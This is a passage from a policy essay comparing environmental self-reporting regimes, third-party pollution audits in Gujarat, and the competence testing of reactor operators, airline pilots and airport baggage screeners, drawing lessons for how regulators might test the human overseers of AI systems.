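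The model assumes that firms calculate, but not all of them do. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report on a conference where researchers and officials debated whether managers' commitment matters more than their systems. One participant with long consulting experience said that companies that set up environmental management systems because they want to manage well get better results than those that do so under pressure. If the same is true of training, compulsory courses will do less good than the voluntary ones that researchers usually study.

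### What happened to toxic releases

According to state figures cited by Coglianese and Lazer, Massachusetts companies cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41 per cent between 1990 and 1999, and toxic emissions fell by 87 per cent. The state gives its planning law at least part of the credit. But many other New England states without comparable laws also had larger falls in emissions than the national average.

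A better test is whether releases fell faster at plants that had to plan than at plants that didn't. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, could make that comparison because 14 states adopted planning laws in the 1990s and the others did not. The study followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time, so a plant that had always been dirty did not count against the law. The total weight of toxic chemicals released fell more at plants under the planning laws. These plants were also more likely to take steps to produce less waste in the first place, which environmental agencies call source reduction.

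Coglianese and Nash report, from an earlier presentation of this research, that plants subject to the laws reduced their toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants elsewhere. The average plant in a later study released about 252,000 pounds a year, so the effect would be large if it occurred every year and much smaller if it accumulated over a decade. Coglianese and Nash don't specify which in their summary.

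This is the best evidence so far that a duty to follow a process can change results. But it assumes that, without the laws, releases would have followed similar paths in both groups of states. States that care enough about pollution to pass a planning law may also inspect factories more strictly or have companies that were already cleaning up. Total weight is also an imperfect measure of danger, because a pound of a mild irritant counts as much as a pound of a potent poison.

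The effect may also not last, because a company that has already found the cheap savings is unlikely to learn as much from its tenth plan as from its first. Massachusetts now lets companies that have completed a plan and two updates replace some later plans with a plan for saving water, energy or materials, or with an environmental management system.

The most serious weakness is that the figures come from plants' own annual reports to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register. Bui (2011), in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, argues that regulators can't check whether these reports are accurate. Two of her findings suggest that this matters. Reported releases tended to rise in states that charged companies a filing fee, perhaps because companies reported differently rather than polluted more. Penalties for failing to report were followed by lower releases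 only for substances that regulators could easily monitor.

Planning could distort reported pollution in either direction. A shop that draws a diagram of its solvent use may discover leaks it had never counted, and report more pollution even though its actual pollution hasn't changed. Or it may switch to an estimation method that gives a lower number. An AI regulator would face the same problem if employers reported their own overseers' catch rates.

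### Why later studies found different effects

Bui and Kapon (2011) followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, a revised version of the same research. They estimate that state pollution prevention programmes reduced an average plant's annual releases by 11 to 15 per cent. The policies they studied were technical assistance, educational outreach, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting. None of these is a duty to plan, so the estimate does not directly support Bennear.

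Both results are harder to interpret because the policies overlap. Massachusetts, for example, requires companies to plan but also offers them free, confidential advice on site. If plants there became cleaner, the advice may have caused some of the improvement that a study of planning laws attributes to the plans. The same problem would arise if a government required AI training and published good test cases in the same year.

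Bui and Kapon also found that information spread between plants in the same industry, even across state borders. A factory in a state without a programme could learn a cheaper process from a competitor in a state with one, and pollute less as a result. Comparing the two would then understate the programme's effect. The free advice biases the comparison in the opposite direction, so it is hard to know whether the published effects of planning are too high or too low.

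Other laws also make the effects harder to isolate. Chemicals that the Clean Air Act regulates make up about half of the releases in the inventory by weight, and companies had to control many of them anyway. Bui and Kapon found that technical assistance reduced releases only of chemicals that conventional rules did not already cover.

In the earlier version of the paper, a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the programmes' effect. Average releases were more than 39 per cent lower after a state adopted a programme than before, but Bui attributed a fall of only about 12 per cent to the programme. The estimated reduction was 24 per cent in states that acted early and 5 per cent in those that acted late. Early states more often offered assistance and grants, while late ones relied more on fees and penalties. The larger effect in early states might mean that help works better than pressure,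 or that those states differed in other ways.

In *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases*, Ranson, Cox and colleagues examined what happens later, when a plant carries out a source reduction project. They studied 334,000 projects at 21,550 plants between 1991 and 2012, comparing each targeted chemical with other chemicals at the same plant and with the same chemical at other plants in the industry. An average project reduced releases of the targeted chemical by 9 to 16 per cent in its first year.

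| Study | What it compares | Plants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennear | Plants that had to plan with plants that did not | Just over 31,000 | Larger falls in total releases, and more source reduction |
| Bui and Kapon | Plants with and without state assistance, awards, fees or penalties | Nearly 6,500 | Annual releases 11–15% lower |
| Ranson and colleagues | Chemicals that a project targeted with chemicals it did not | 21,550 | Releases of the targeted chemical 9–16% lower in the first year |

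The percentages are similar but measure different things. Together, the studies make it plausible that planning laws lead to more projects and that projects reduce pollution. The evidence for the second effect is weaker for reluctant companies, because most of the projects that Ranson and colleagues studied were voluntary.

Results also depended on the type of project. Changing raw materials reduced releases a lot, while better inventory control, such as clearer labels and using up old stock, had no detectable effect. A company that only wants something to put in its plan can choose clearer labels. Similarly, an employer that only wants its overseers to count as trained can choose an online course over practice on real files, and a regulator's statistics will show either one as training.

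None of these studies measured what anyone at the plants understood. They support the view that making an organisation examine its own problem can improve results, particularly when the organisation benefits from solving the problem. They don't show that requiring people to take a course makes them competent.

### Auditors whom the polluter pays

Independent checks make self-reported figures more useful, but the checker may not be independent in practice. Coglianese and Lazer warn that private certifiers probably have an incentive to be at least slightly lax to please their clients. A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how lax such checkers can be.

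Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they choose and pay. The rules described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) look strict on paper. Each audit team needs members with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. The regulator recertifies the teams every two years and can disqualify auditors who file false reports. No firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

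Even so, factories in the ordinary system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Taking and analysing the samples would normally cost far more than that, so some auditors were probably not taking all of them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. The new arrangement had four parts:

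- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

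Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates, a kind of air pollution, auditors had reported 7 per cent of these factories as over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Auditors had reported 73 per cent of factories as just below the limit, but the colleges found only 19 per cent there. Across all the pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

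Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it the most. Those factories risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. Their qualifications had not changed, so incompetence cannot explain the false reports. The degrees and recertification had ensured that auditors knew how to measure pollution, but not that they would report the results truthfully.

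Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much each of the four changes contributed, because all four were introduced together. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without random assignment, for example, a factory could still hire an auditor known for leniency, and without repeat visits, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They caution that the results may not apply in other industries or countries.

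### Who should test the overseers

An employer that has to prove its overseers' competence is in much the same position as a factory in Gujarat. It wants its staff to pass, and if it chooses and pays the examiner, an examiner who fails many of them may not be hired again. Requiring the examiner to hold a certificate won't remove the incentive to pass them.

The conflict of interest is stronger for a competence test than for a Massachusetts plan. The finishing shop has little to gain from a planner who lies about its options, because an honest plan doesn't oblige it to do anything. At worst, it would probably want a signature on a thin plan that cost less to prepare. An employer whose caseworkers fail a compulsory test may have to take them off the job, so it has much more reason to look for a lenient examiner. Regulators who turn a process duty into an outcome duty therefore need to look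 more closely at who does the checking.

Suppliers of AI systems would face the same conflict if they prepared test files for their customers. If a supplier chose errors that were easy to spot, its customers' staff would pass and its software would look safer to use. A regulator could let suppliers contribute files but have someone else choose which ones to use.

A regulator could adapt each part of the Gujarat arrangement by assigning examiners to employers at random, paying them a fixed fee from a common fund, and having a second examiner retest some of the overseers on new files. Examiners' pay for accuracy would depend on how closely their results matched the retests.

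Retesting needn't be expensive, because its purpose is to check the examiner, not each caseworker. Suppose an examiner reports that 50 caseworkers caught an average of 85 per cent of planted errors. Within a couple of weeks, a second examiner retests ten of them with 20 errors each. If those ten averaged 85 per cent in the original test but only 60 per cent in the retest, the gap is far too large to be due to chance. An examiner who knew that a retest was possible would have good reason to report honestly.

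The regulator should also look for scores that cluster just above the pass mark, as the false pollution readings clustered just below the limit. Clustering alone wouldn't prove cheating, since employers may train people only until they can pass. Similarly, factories might have been cleaning up just enough to comply, and Duflo and colleagues could rule that out only with repeat readings.

Employers could still choose their own trainers. If an independent examiner tests the caseworkers, the employer has a reason to hire an effective trainer and not just a cheap one. A company that both teaches the course and marks the test has a reason to report that its teaching worked.

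Such a scheme would need funding that doesn't pass directly from employers to their examiners. Duflo and colleagues raised the central fund for their study, but a permanent scheme would need a levy. Massachusetts already charges each company covered by its planning law an annual fee based on the number of people it employs and listed chemicals it uses. An AI regulator could similarly charge deployers based on the number of high-risk systems they use and the number of people who oversee them.

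## Reactor operators and airline pilots: competence tested by examination

Few workers face stricter competence tests than reactor operators and airline pilots. Those who fail a test normally stop work until they pass another. Operators and pilots both supervise machinery that mostly runs itself, so their jobs resemble AI oversight more closely than a cook's or a solvent planner's does.

### Three Mile Island

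On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed, then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They also concluded from a gauge that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

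The 1979 report of the presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that training at Three Mile Island met the federal standard, and that the plant's candidates had scored above the national average in the federal licensing examinations. The training still had not prepared the operators for this accident. They had passed a thorough government test on a course that left out the main hazard, as BP's operators at Texas City might have done.

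Congress responded with a law in January 1983. It directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and their operators, to set rules on simulator training, operating tests and repeat examinations, and on training for other plant staff. The NRC eventually imposed an outcome duty on control-room operators and something closer to a process duty on other staff.

### What a reactor operator has to pass

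Part 55 of the NRC's regulations requires each control-room operator to hold a personal licence. Travers (1998), in *Requirements for Initial Operator Licensing Examinations*, a paper by the NRC's senior manager, describes what a candidate had to pass at the time:

- a written test on the physics and equipment common to all reactors;
- a written examination on the candidate's own plant, including its emergency procedures;
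- an operating test, in which the candidate handles simulated faults as part of a crew, carries out individual tasks around the plant and deals with administrative requirements.

The NRC has since merged the general physics test into the examination on the candidate's own plant, according to the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026).

During the simulator test, an NRC examiner watches each candidate. If a simulated valve sticks open, the examiner can see whether the candidate notices, what he concludes from conflicting gauges, and whether he tells the rest of the crew. A written question about stuck valves would test much less, because the candidate would already know which fault to think about.

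A licence lasts six years. During that time the plant must give each operator an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years.

Candidates also need experience. In 1998 they had to make five significant changes to the power level of a real reactor. In 2000 the NRC proposed a rule that would let them make some of these changes on a simulator, provided it reproduced the behaviour of the plant's own reactor core.

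### Training for other plant staff

For technicians, maintenance workers and other staff, the NRC first tried persuasion. In March 1985 it published a policy statement that listed five elements of acceptable training and encouraged plants to seek accreditation from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-regulatory body. According to an NRC history, the institute soon accredited 131 training programmes at 31 sites, and its president warned that companies missing its deadlines would "suffer considerable public embarrassment".

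The NRC reviewed the results after two years, concluded that accreditation was working and decided not to write binding rules. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued. The law allowed the NRC to issue either regulations or "other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance", so the NRC argued that it could choose guidance. But under the law, either one had to "establish" instructional "requirements". In *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Chief Judge Wald (1990) ruled that a requirement has to be mandatory.

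The NRC replied that its inspections and the threat of enforcement made the policy a requirement in practice. But its lawyer conceded that the agency could not punish a plant merely for ignoring the policy and would first have to show that the plant was unsafe under some other rule. Wald said that to call compliance a requirement under those conditions was "to mock the word".

The court found only that Congress had ordered something stronger, not that the training was bad or that accreditation had failed. A regulator that relies on voluntary guidance for AI oversight would face the same difficulty as the NRC, even if most employers followed the guidance. An inspector who found an untrained overseer would have to prove some other breach, perhaps after the overseer had already approved wrongful refusals.

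The nuclear industry argued that binding rules would make plants less safe because companies would do only the legal minimum. The court told the industry to take that argument to Congress. The worry is reasonable because at Texas City, BP kept the training the law required and cut much of the rest.

### The 1993 training rule

The NRC complied with the ruling in the NRC's *Training and Qualification of Nuclear Power Plant Personnel* (1993). The rule covers nine groups of staff, such as electrical maintenance workers and chemistry technicians, and requires their employer to use a "systems approach to training". For a technician who maintains water-level gauges, the employer would go through five steps:

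1. Analyse the job. She has to calibrate gauges and recognise one that has stuck.
2. Turn this into learning objectives, such as finding a stuck gauge from other instruments.
3. Design the training and give it.
4. Evaluate whether she has met the objectives.
5. Evaluate the programme and revise it, for example if technicians keep missing the same fault at work.

The employer must also keep enough records for an inspector to check the programme. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Training and qualification of nuclear power plant personnel* requires managers to review the programme's effectiveness periodically.

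| | Control-room operators | Other listed staff |
|---|---|---|
| **What the law requires** | A personal licence | A training programme run by the employer |
| **Evidence of competence** | Written examination and operating test | The employer's own evaluation of each trainee |
| **Who sets the standard** | The NRC | The employer, from its analysis of the job |
| **Who decides whether the person passes** | The NRC for the first licence, mostly the employer afterwards | The employer |

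This rule is more demanding than the "received and understood" test for chemical workers. Training must be based on the job, so a course that omitted stuck gauges would be deficient. The rule also comes close to an outcome duty, because the NRC defines qualified staff as people who have completed the training "as evidenced by meeting the job performance requirements". But the employer writes those requirements and judges whether someone meets them.

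The rule also treats experienced people sensibly. The NRC explains that an employer has to train someone only if comparing her skills with the job's requirements reveals a gap. Under such a rule, a caseworker with twenty years' experience could skip the parts of the course she had already mastered, but her agency would have to check that she knew them.

The rule changed little in practice. The NRC expected accredited programmes to stay the same, anticipated no extra cost for the plants that had them, and accepted continued accreditation as one way to comply. The rule mainly let inspectors enforce what most plants already did. Comparing plant safety before and after it would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether this kind of training works.

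A training system can also miss a task. *The Importance of Nuclear Training*, a blog post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, describes a reactor where workers had refitted the lid of the reactor vessel after maintenance. Workers could check that the lid was secure in two ways, but the plant's owner had stopped training them in either one more than ten years earlier. They misread both monitoring systems and left the nuts too loose. As pressure rose during the startup, the lid lifted and cooling water escaped. One case can't establish how common such gaps are, but it shows why an employer has to keep checking its analysis of the job.

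### Who examines the operators

From 1987, to renew a licence, an operator had to pass a written examination and an operating test conducted by the NRC, as well as the plant's own tests. The NRC dropped its own examination seven years later. Its *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994) argued that NRC examiners were largely duplicating the plants' work and would improve safety more by inspecting how plants trained and tested their staff.

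While the NRC was examining operators, the share who passed had risen from 83 to 91 per cent by 1991. The NRC also used these examinations to judge each plant's programme for retraining and retesting operators. It found 10 of the first 79 programmes unsatisfactory (13 per cent), but only 6 of the next 120 (5 per cent). Plants may have trained their operators better because they knew outsiders would test them. They may also have learned what the examiners liked to ask, and the pass rates don't show which of these caused the improvement.

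In a 1991 trial, NRC examiners and the plants' own evaluators graded the same crews separately and reached the same results. This showed that the evaluators knew how to grade, but it was weaker evidence that they would grade as strictly when no NRC examiner was in the room. In Gujarat, auditors who knew how to measure pollution reported it honestly only after their incentives changed.

Of 42 public comments on the proposal to end the NRC's examinations, 36 supported it and six opposed it. Vermont objected that the NRC had discovered the poor retraining programme at the Vermont Yankee plant only because it examined operators itself. The NRC answered that its new inspections would also have found the problem. Illinois proposed keeping an independent test of all licensed operators every six years, alongside routine inspections.

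Two of the NRC's five commissioners had also wanted its staff to be free to examine operators at any plant, and the NRC's *Operators' Licenses* (1993) includes their reasons. Commissioner Rogers thought discretionary examinations would encourage plants to keep up their training, and that results from good plants would give the NRC a benchmark for the rest. Commissioner Curtiss wanted to confirm that the new inspections worked before relying on them. The majority thought inspections, examinations of new operators and the NRC inspectors stationed at each plant were enough. Under the final rule, the NRC examines operators at renewal only when it has a reason, such as serious operator errors or allegations about the training.

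According to a comment in the NRC's 1994 rule, plants commonly rearranged their crews for the NRC's own examinations so that people whose licences were about to expire could take them together. As a result, the NRC was testing crews that did not normally work together, a drawback that the examinations' defenders did not mention. An AI regulator that tests overseers should test them with the colleagues, software and time limits they have at work.

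### When the employer writes the examination

The NRC kept control of the first examination but gave plants a larger part in it. Between October 1995 and June 1998, plants wrote 102 examinations for new operators. Travers reports that nearly all of them needed changes before the NRC would approve them. They needed 10 to 20 changes on average, about as many as examinations written by the NRC's own contractors often needed. In the 1997 financial year, however, about 40 per cent of the plants' examinations needed significant changes, and the NRC had to delay about 10 per cent.

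Most of the changes made the wrong answers to multiple-choice questions more plausible, which can decide who passes. Suppose a candidate knows 60 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest, and each question has four options. If all the options look plausible, he will score about 70 per cent and fail, since the NRC expects a minimally qualified candidate to reach 80. If he can see that two of the options are absurd, he will guess right half the time, score about 80 per cent and may well pass. An employer could make a quiz on AI much easier by using absurd wrong answers, without changing the subjects or the pass mark.

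The plants may not have intended to make the examinations easy. Travers offers several possible explanations, including unclear guidance, writers who did not know how to design a good test, and too little time. Whatever the reason, the NRC's review protected the standard. An employer that writes its own test of AI overseers would need a similar review.

The NRC also had to keep the examinations secure and prevent plants from tailoring them to what they had taught. In 1981, two shift supervisors at the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island cheated on a licensing examination. After plants began writing the examinations, several security incidents occurred, and the NRC then required such plants to adopt security procedures. It also barred instructors from writing questions on the topics they had taught. One NRC examiner warned that plants could still favour topics they had emphasised in class,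 so the NRC tightened the rules on choosing topics.

The NRC was less strict about questions that candidates had seen before. An examiner proposed that any question from a bank available to candidates should count as a test of memory, however much reasoning it seemed to require. The NRC agreed that this was "a valid concern" but did nothing, because new questions would be a burden to write and probably make the examination harder. Examiners will be similarly tempted to reuse AI test files that candidates have already seen.

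Since the NRC's *Initial Licensed Operator Examination Requirements* (1999), plants have been able to prepare, supervise and grade the written examination. Under the plan Travers proposed, the NRC still approved each written examination and gave the operating test itself. This division of labour is sensible because the plant knows its equipment best and the public examiner keeps the part of the test closest to the job.

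### What the pass rates show

Before 1996, the NRC wrote all the examinations, and between 92 and 95 per cent of new reactor operators passed the written part each year. On the 102 examinations that plants wrote, 93 per cent passed. Travers concluded that the standard had not fallen.

The pass rate depends on the training, on how plants select candidates and on the questions. Plants give candidates a trial examination first and decide who is ready, so a pass rate above 90 per cent doesn't mean that the examination is easy. It also doesn't show that those who pass are safe operators. Candidates did unusually poorly on two examinations that the NRC wrote in 1997, and the NRC could not say whether they were worse trained or the examinations were harder.

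A regulator would most like to know whether operators with better exam results run reactors more safely, but the NRC's rules and papers give little evidence on this. The NRC chose the systems approach partly because success in training "can predict satisfactory on-the-job performance", but it published no correlation. It also stated that operators' poor performance usually had its root cause in weak training programmes at their plants, but this was a judgement from experience, not a measurement. Serious accidents are too rare to show whether better results make operation safer, and the above-average scores at Three Mile Island are a reason not to assume that they do.

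The simulator test is more likely to measure competence, because candidates have to do a large part of the job. But this argument relies on the test resembling the job, and the two differ in that candidates know something is about to go wrong. Airlines have better evidence of how much that matters.

### Hours of experience or proof of skill

American airline pilots have to prove their skill repeatedly. Under the traditional rules, a captain takes a proficiency check at least once a year, usually in a simulator, with another check or simulator training in between. The check includes set emergencies, such as an engine failure during take-off. The examiner is often another pilot at the same airline whom the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved, so even aviation does not rely entirely on government examiners.

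US law also requires experience. In February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The aircraft had become too slow, and when a warning went off that it was about to stall (lose lift), the captain pulled the nose up instead of lowering it. Congress responded in 2010 by requiring new co-pilots to hold the same certificate as captains. Co-pilots could previously start with about 250 hours of flying. The certificate normally takes 1,500, though military pilots and some graduates of aviation courses need fewer.

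The certificate requires tests as well as 1,500 hours of flight time. But the hours requirement excludes a pilot with 900 hours who could pass every test, and it counts an hour in calm weather over a familiar airfield the same as an hour in a storm. Flight hours are easy to verify, like attendance at a course. A rule requiring AI overseers to have two years' experience would have the same strengths and weaknesses.

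The crash was a poor argument for this number because both pilots already had enough hours. The captain had 3,379 and the co-pilot 2,244. The captain had also failed several earlier flight tests before passing on later attempts, which suggests that his test record was more of a warning than his hours. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation found that the stall training airlines gave at the time did not fully prepare crews for an unexpected stall.

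When the FAA put the law into effect in 2013, it said it could not find a quantifiable relationship between the 1,500-hour requirement and accidents. The *Pilot Source Study* (Smith, Bjerke and colleagues, 2010) had instead examined how well 2,156 pilots hired by regional airlines between 2005 and 2009 did in training. Those who arrived with 500 to 1,000 hours did best. The study was observational, and airlines may have hired pilots with few hours only if they were unusually promising. The researchers also worked at universities that train pilots, which benefit if quality of training counts for more than hours.

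Supporters of the rule cite the safety record. The passenger airlines it covers had no crash that killed more than one person from 2009 until January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington. But serious crashes were already rare, and the government also introduced stricter limits on pilots' working hours and better stall training during those years, so the record doesn't show whether the 1,500-hour requirement had a large benefit or none.

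### Emergencies that pilots don't expect

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested whether standard checks show how pilots would cope with real emergencies. They had noticed that accident reports often described pilots responding wrongly to events they had practised many times. One possible reason was that pilots know what will happen in a check. They get plenty of practice at responding to an emergency, but little at recognising one and deciding how to respond.

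In a simulator, eighteen airline pilots faced three events that regularly appear in their training and tests: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the events both as training usually presents them and less predictably, as they might occur on an ordinary flight.

In a typical stall exercise, for example, the pilot deliberately slows the aircraft, waits for the warning and recovers. He knows what the warning means because he has just caused it. In an unexpected stall, he is busy with something else and may first have to decide whether the warning is real.

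The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the events came in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the events came unexpectedly. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may have learned rote responses that transfer only modestly to other situations.

The experiment compared pilots with themselves, so differences in talent or experience cannot explain the gap. Eighteen pilots are too few to estimate precisely how large the gap is for airline pilots in general. The pilots still knew they were in a simulator, where people expect trouble, so a real emergency might surprise them more.

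The variation among pilots matters as much as their average performance. A regulator who saw only the familiar version would have concluded that all the pilots were about equally competent. In the mammogram experiment, too, beginners and experts performed similarly until the AI was wrong.

Predictable tests therefore probably overstate how competent AI overseers are. Suppose a welfare agency tests its caseworkers every March on forty files, and ten of them always contain a mistake about income. The caseworkers will soon learn to check the income and keep looking until they have found ten errors. Their scores will rise, but they may be no better at noticing in June that the software has confused two tenants. The agency should vary the number and kind of errors, and sometimes include none.

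### How airlines have changed their tests

Airlines address this problem mainly through evidence-based training. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, published a manual on the method in 2013, and European rules now let airlines use the method in place of the traditional checks. Its designers used data from accidents, routine flights and training to decide which threats crews should practise for each generation of aircraft.

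A session begins with a realistic flight in the simulator, and the crew doesn't know what will go wrong. An instructor assesses flying as well as broader competencies, such as situational awareness, decision-making and workload management. The crew then practises manoeuvres and works through further scenarios, focusing mostly on what it did badly. In the United States, airlines in a voluntary FAA programme similarly test some manoeuvres on a "first look", before pilots can practise them.

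There is some evidence that unpredictable practice helps pilots handle surprises. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) trained two groups of ten pilots in a simulator. One group practised in a predictable order, while the other faced varied problems without warning and coped better with a later surprise. The groups were small, and the study doesn't show how long the benefit lasts or whether it prevents accidents. But it suggests that employers can train people to handle surprises. A similar comparison is still missing for AI overseers.

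Tests of broad competencies are more realistic but often harder to mark consistently. An examiner can measure whether a pilot held his altitude to within 100 feet, but two examiners may disagree about whether he managed his workload well. Someone who loses a job over that kind of judgment has more reason to dispute the result. A test of AI oversight can be both realistic and consistently marked if the examiner knows the right answer to each file. The examiner can give a caseworker an unpredictable set of cases and still count exactly how many errors she caught.

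Even so, pilots know when they are in a simulator. Only unannounced tests during normal work, like the planted threats that airport screeners face, can show whether people stay alert when they don't expect to be tested.

### Checking whether pilots monitor the automation

Airline pilots spend much of each flight watching the autopilot and other automatic systems, the part of their work most relevant to AI. The FAA has found this part hard to test. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016), a report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that the FAA had no sufficient process for assessing whether pilots could monitor automation. It also found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand, which they must be able to do when the automation fails.

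Poor monitoring contributed to the crash of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 in San Francisco in July 2013. The crew believed the automatic throttle was maintaining their speed on the approach, but one of the captain's actions had stopped it from doing so. The pilots noticed how slow the aircraft had become too late to keep it from hitting a sea wall short of the runway, and three passengers died. Asiana is a South Korean airline, so the crash is not evidence about the FAA's checks, but the pilots had passed tests of their own and knew how to fly at the right speed.

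The inspector general recommended that the FAA define measures of monitoring that airlines could use to train and evaluate pilots. The FAA had already adopted a rule in 2013 that required airlines to train pilots in monitoring by 2019. But without such measures, the FAA would know only that the training had taken place.

Monitoring is hard to test because a good monitor usually does nothing visible. An examiner can see a pilot correct the speed, but cannot tell whether a pilot looking at the speed display is thinking about it. The examiner has to create a discrepancy and see how long the pilot takes to notice. For an AI overseer, that means giving her outputs that look normal but are wrong. A regulator that copied only the more familiar parts of a pilot's check might test whether she can operate the override button, but not whether she would notice when it was needed.

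### What makes these tests affordable

Reactor examinations take a lot of work, but there are few operators. In 1993 the NRC expected to hold only 700 to 800 new-operator examinations a year. Travers estimated that when the NRC wrote an examination for a plant's group of candidates, the job took about eight months of one person's time, compared with four months when the plant wrote it. With 17 staff, the NRC could prepare about 25 to 30 such examinations a year or review 50 to 55. Letting plants write them also allowed the NRC to drop contractors that had cost it about $3 million a year.

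AI oversight could involve far more people. If a country had 100,000 overseers and each needed half a day alone with an examiner, it would need about 230 full-time examiners, not counting the work of writing the tests. But most of the examining could be automated. A caseworker already does her job on a screen, so her employer doesn't need to build a replica of a control room or cockpit, and a computer can compare her decisions with the right answers.

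Writing a test for AI overseers would probably cost more than giving it. Pilots of the same type of aircraft can take nearly the same check, and the aircraft changes slowly over decades. Reactors are less standardized, but each stays largely the same for years, so a plant can spread the cost of its simulator over many crews. AI software may change every few months, and someone would have to update the test files each time.

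Nuclear and aviation regulators can also justify expensive tests because a single mistake may kill many people. A wrongly refused loan does much less harm, although a faulty system can repeat the error thousands of times. The case for expensive tests is therefore strongest where many overseers use the same system for serious decisions, such as benefits software used nationwide.

Even the nuclear industry may get more flexible tests. Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reports that in September the NRC proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff, as part of a broad revision of its rules. The NRC's new rules for advanced reactors also divide plants into "self-reliant-mitigation" and "interaction-dependent-mitigation" facilities (Code of Federal Regulations, *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*). As the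 names suggest, the two classes differ in how much safety in an accident depends on the operators, and it is reasonable to demand less proof of competence from operators when less depends on them.

An AI regulator could apply the same idea, but it should relax the overseer's test only after the supplier has proved that the system is safe without her. For a tool that only one company uses, the 1993 training rule is a cheaper model than a national examination. The company would analyse what its overseers have to notice, train them to notice it and record whether they could. An inspector would check whether the analysis included the tool's known faults.

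## Airport screeners: competence measured with planted threats

Airports can test how alert baggage screeners are during ordinary work, which airlines can't do with pilots in a simulator. Software adds guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images that screeners inspect, and records how many they report. Screening resembles AI oversight because nearly every bag is harmless, just as nearly every output of a good AI system is correct.

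### How threat image projection works

The software is called threat image projection, or TIP. When a rucksack passes through the machine, TIP may add a pistol to the image on the screener's monitor. If she presses the button for a suspicious item, she sees a message that the pistol was a test and inspects the image again without it. If she lets the bag through, she sees a message showing what she missed. If she presses the button when TIP has added nothing, someone searches the bag.

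The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales quote Broadbent's 1964 remark that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

At cabin baggage checkpoints, TIP projects a threat into the image of a real bag. For hold baggage, where screeners often can't see the luggage itself, it can show a complete image of a bag that isn't there. With complete images, the examiner can check beforehand that each one looks real and mix in harmless bags to measure how often a screener raises a false alarm. Complete images don't work at a checkpoint because the screener can see which bags are on the belt.

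### What the rules require of screeners

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets conditions for using TIP. Nothing may warn the screener that a test image is coming. The screener must log in with her own identifier, and the system must be able to store her results for at least 12 months. National authorities must regularly check that the images are realistic and that the image libraries are up to date.

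The regulation also requires screeners to pass a standardised image test before they start. They must renew their certificates at least every three years by passing the test again and having their performance at work evaluated. In between, they need at least six hours of image training and testing every six months. According to a UK government notice on Contracts Finder, airports can use TIP instead of this recurrent training if they have a much larger "training" library.

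Poor scores have consequences. At many airports, a screener whose TIP score falls below the minimum must retrain and pass an image test before she can return to the X-ray machine, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

In the United States, a 2001 law requires airport screeners to have 40 hours of classroom instruction, 60 hours of on-the-job training and an examination, then a yearly evaluation. A screener who fails an operational test may not do that task again until she completes remedial training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that screeners must also retrain if their monthly Threat Image Projection (TIP) performance drops below a set standard.

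Both systems combine a process duty with an outcome duty. The required hours give every screener some practice, and the tests identify those who haven't learned enough from it. The EU also regulates working conditions. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, quotes a rule that cabin baggage screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then stop for at least ten. A caseworker who reviews an AI system's recommendations all day may need a similar limit, though the right limit for reading files may not be 20 minutes.

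### How well a score measures one person

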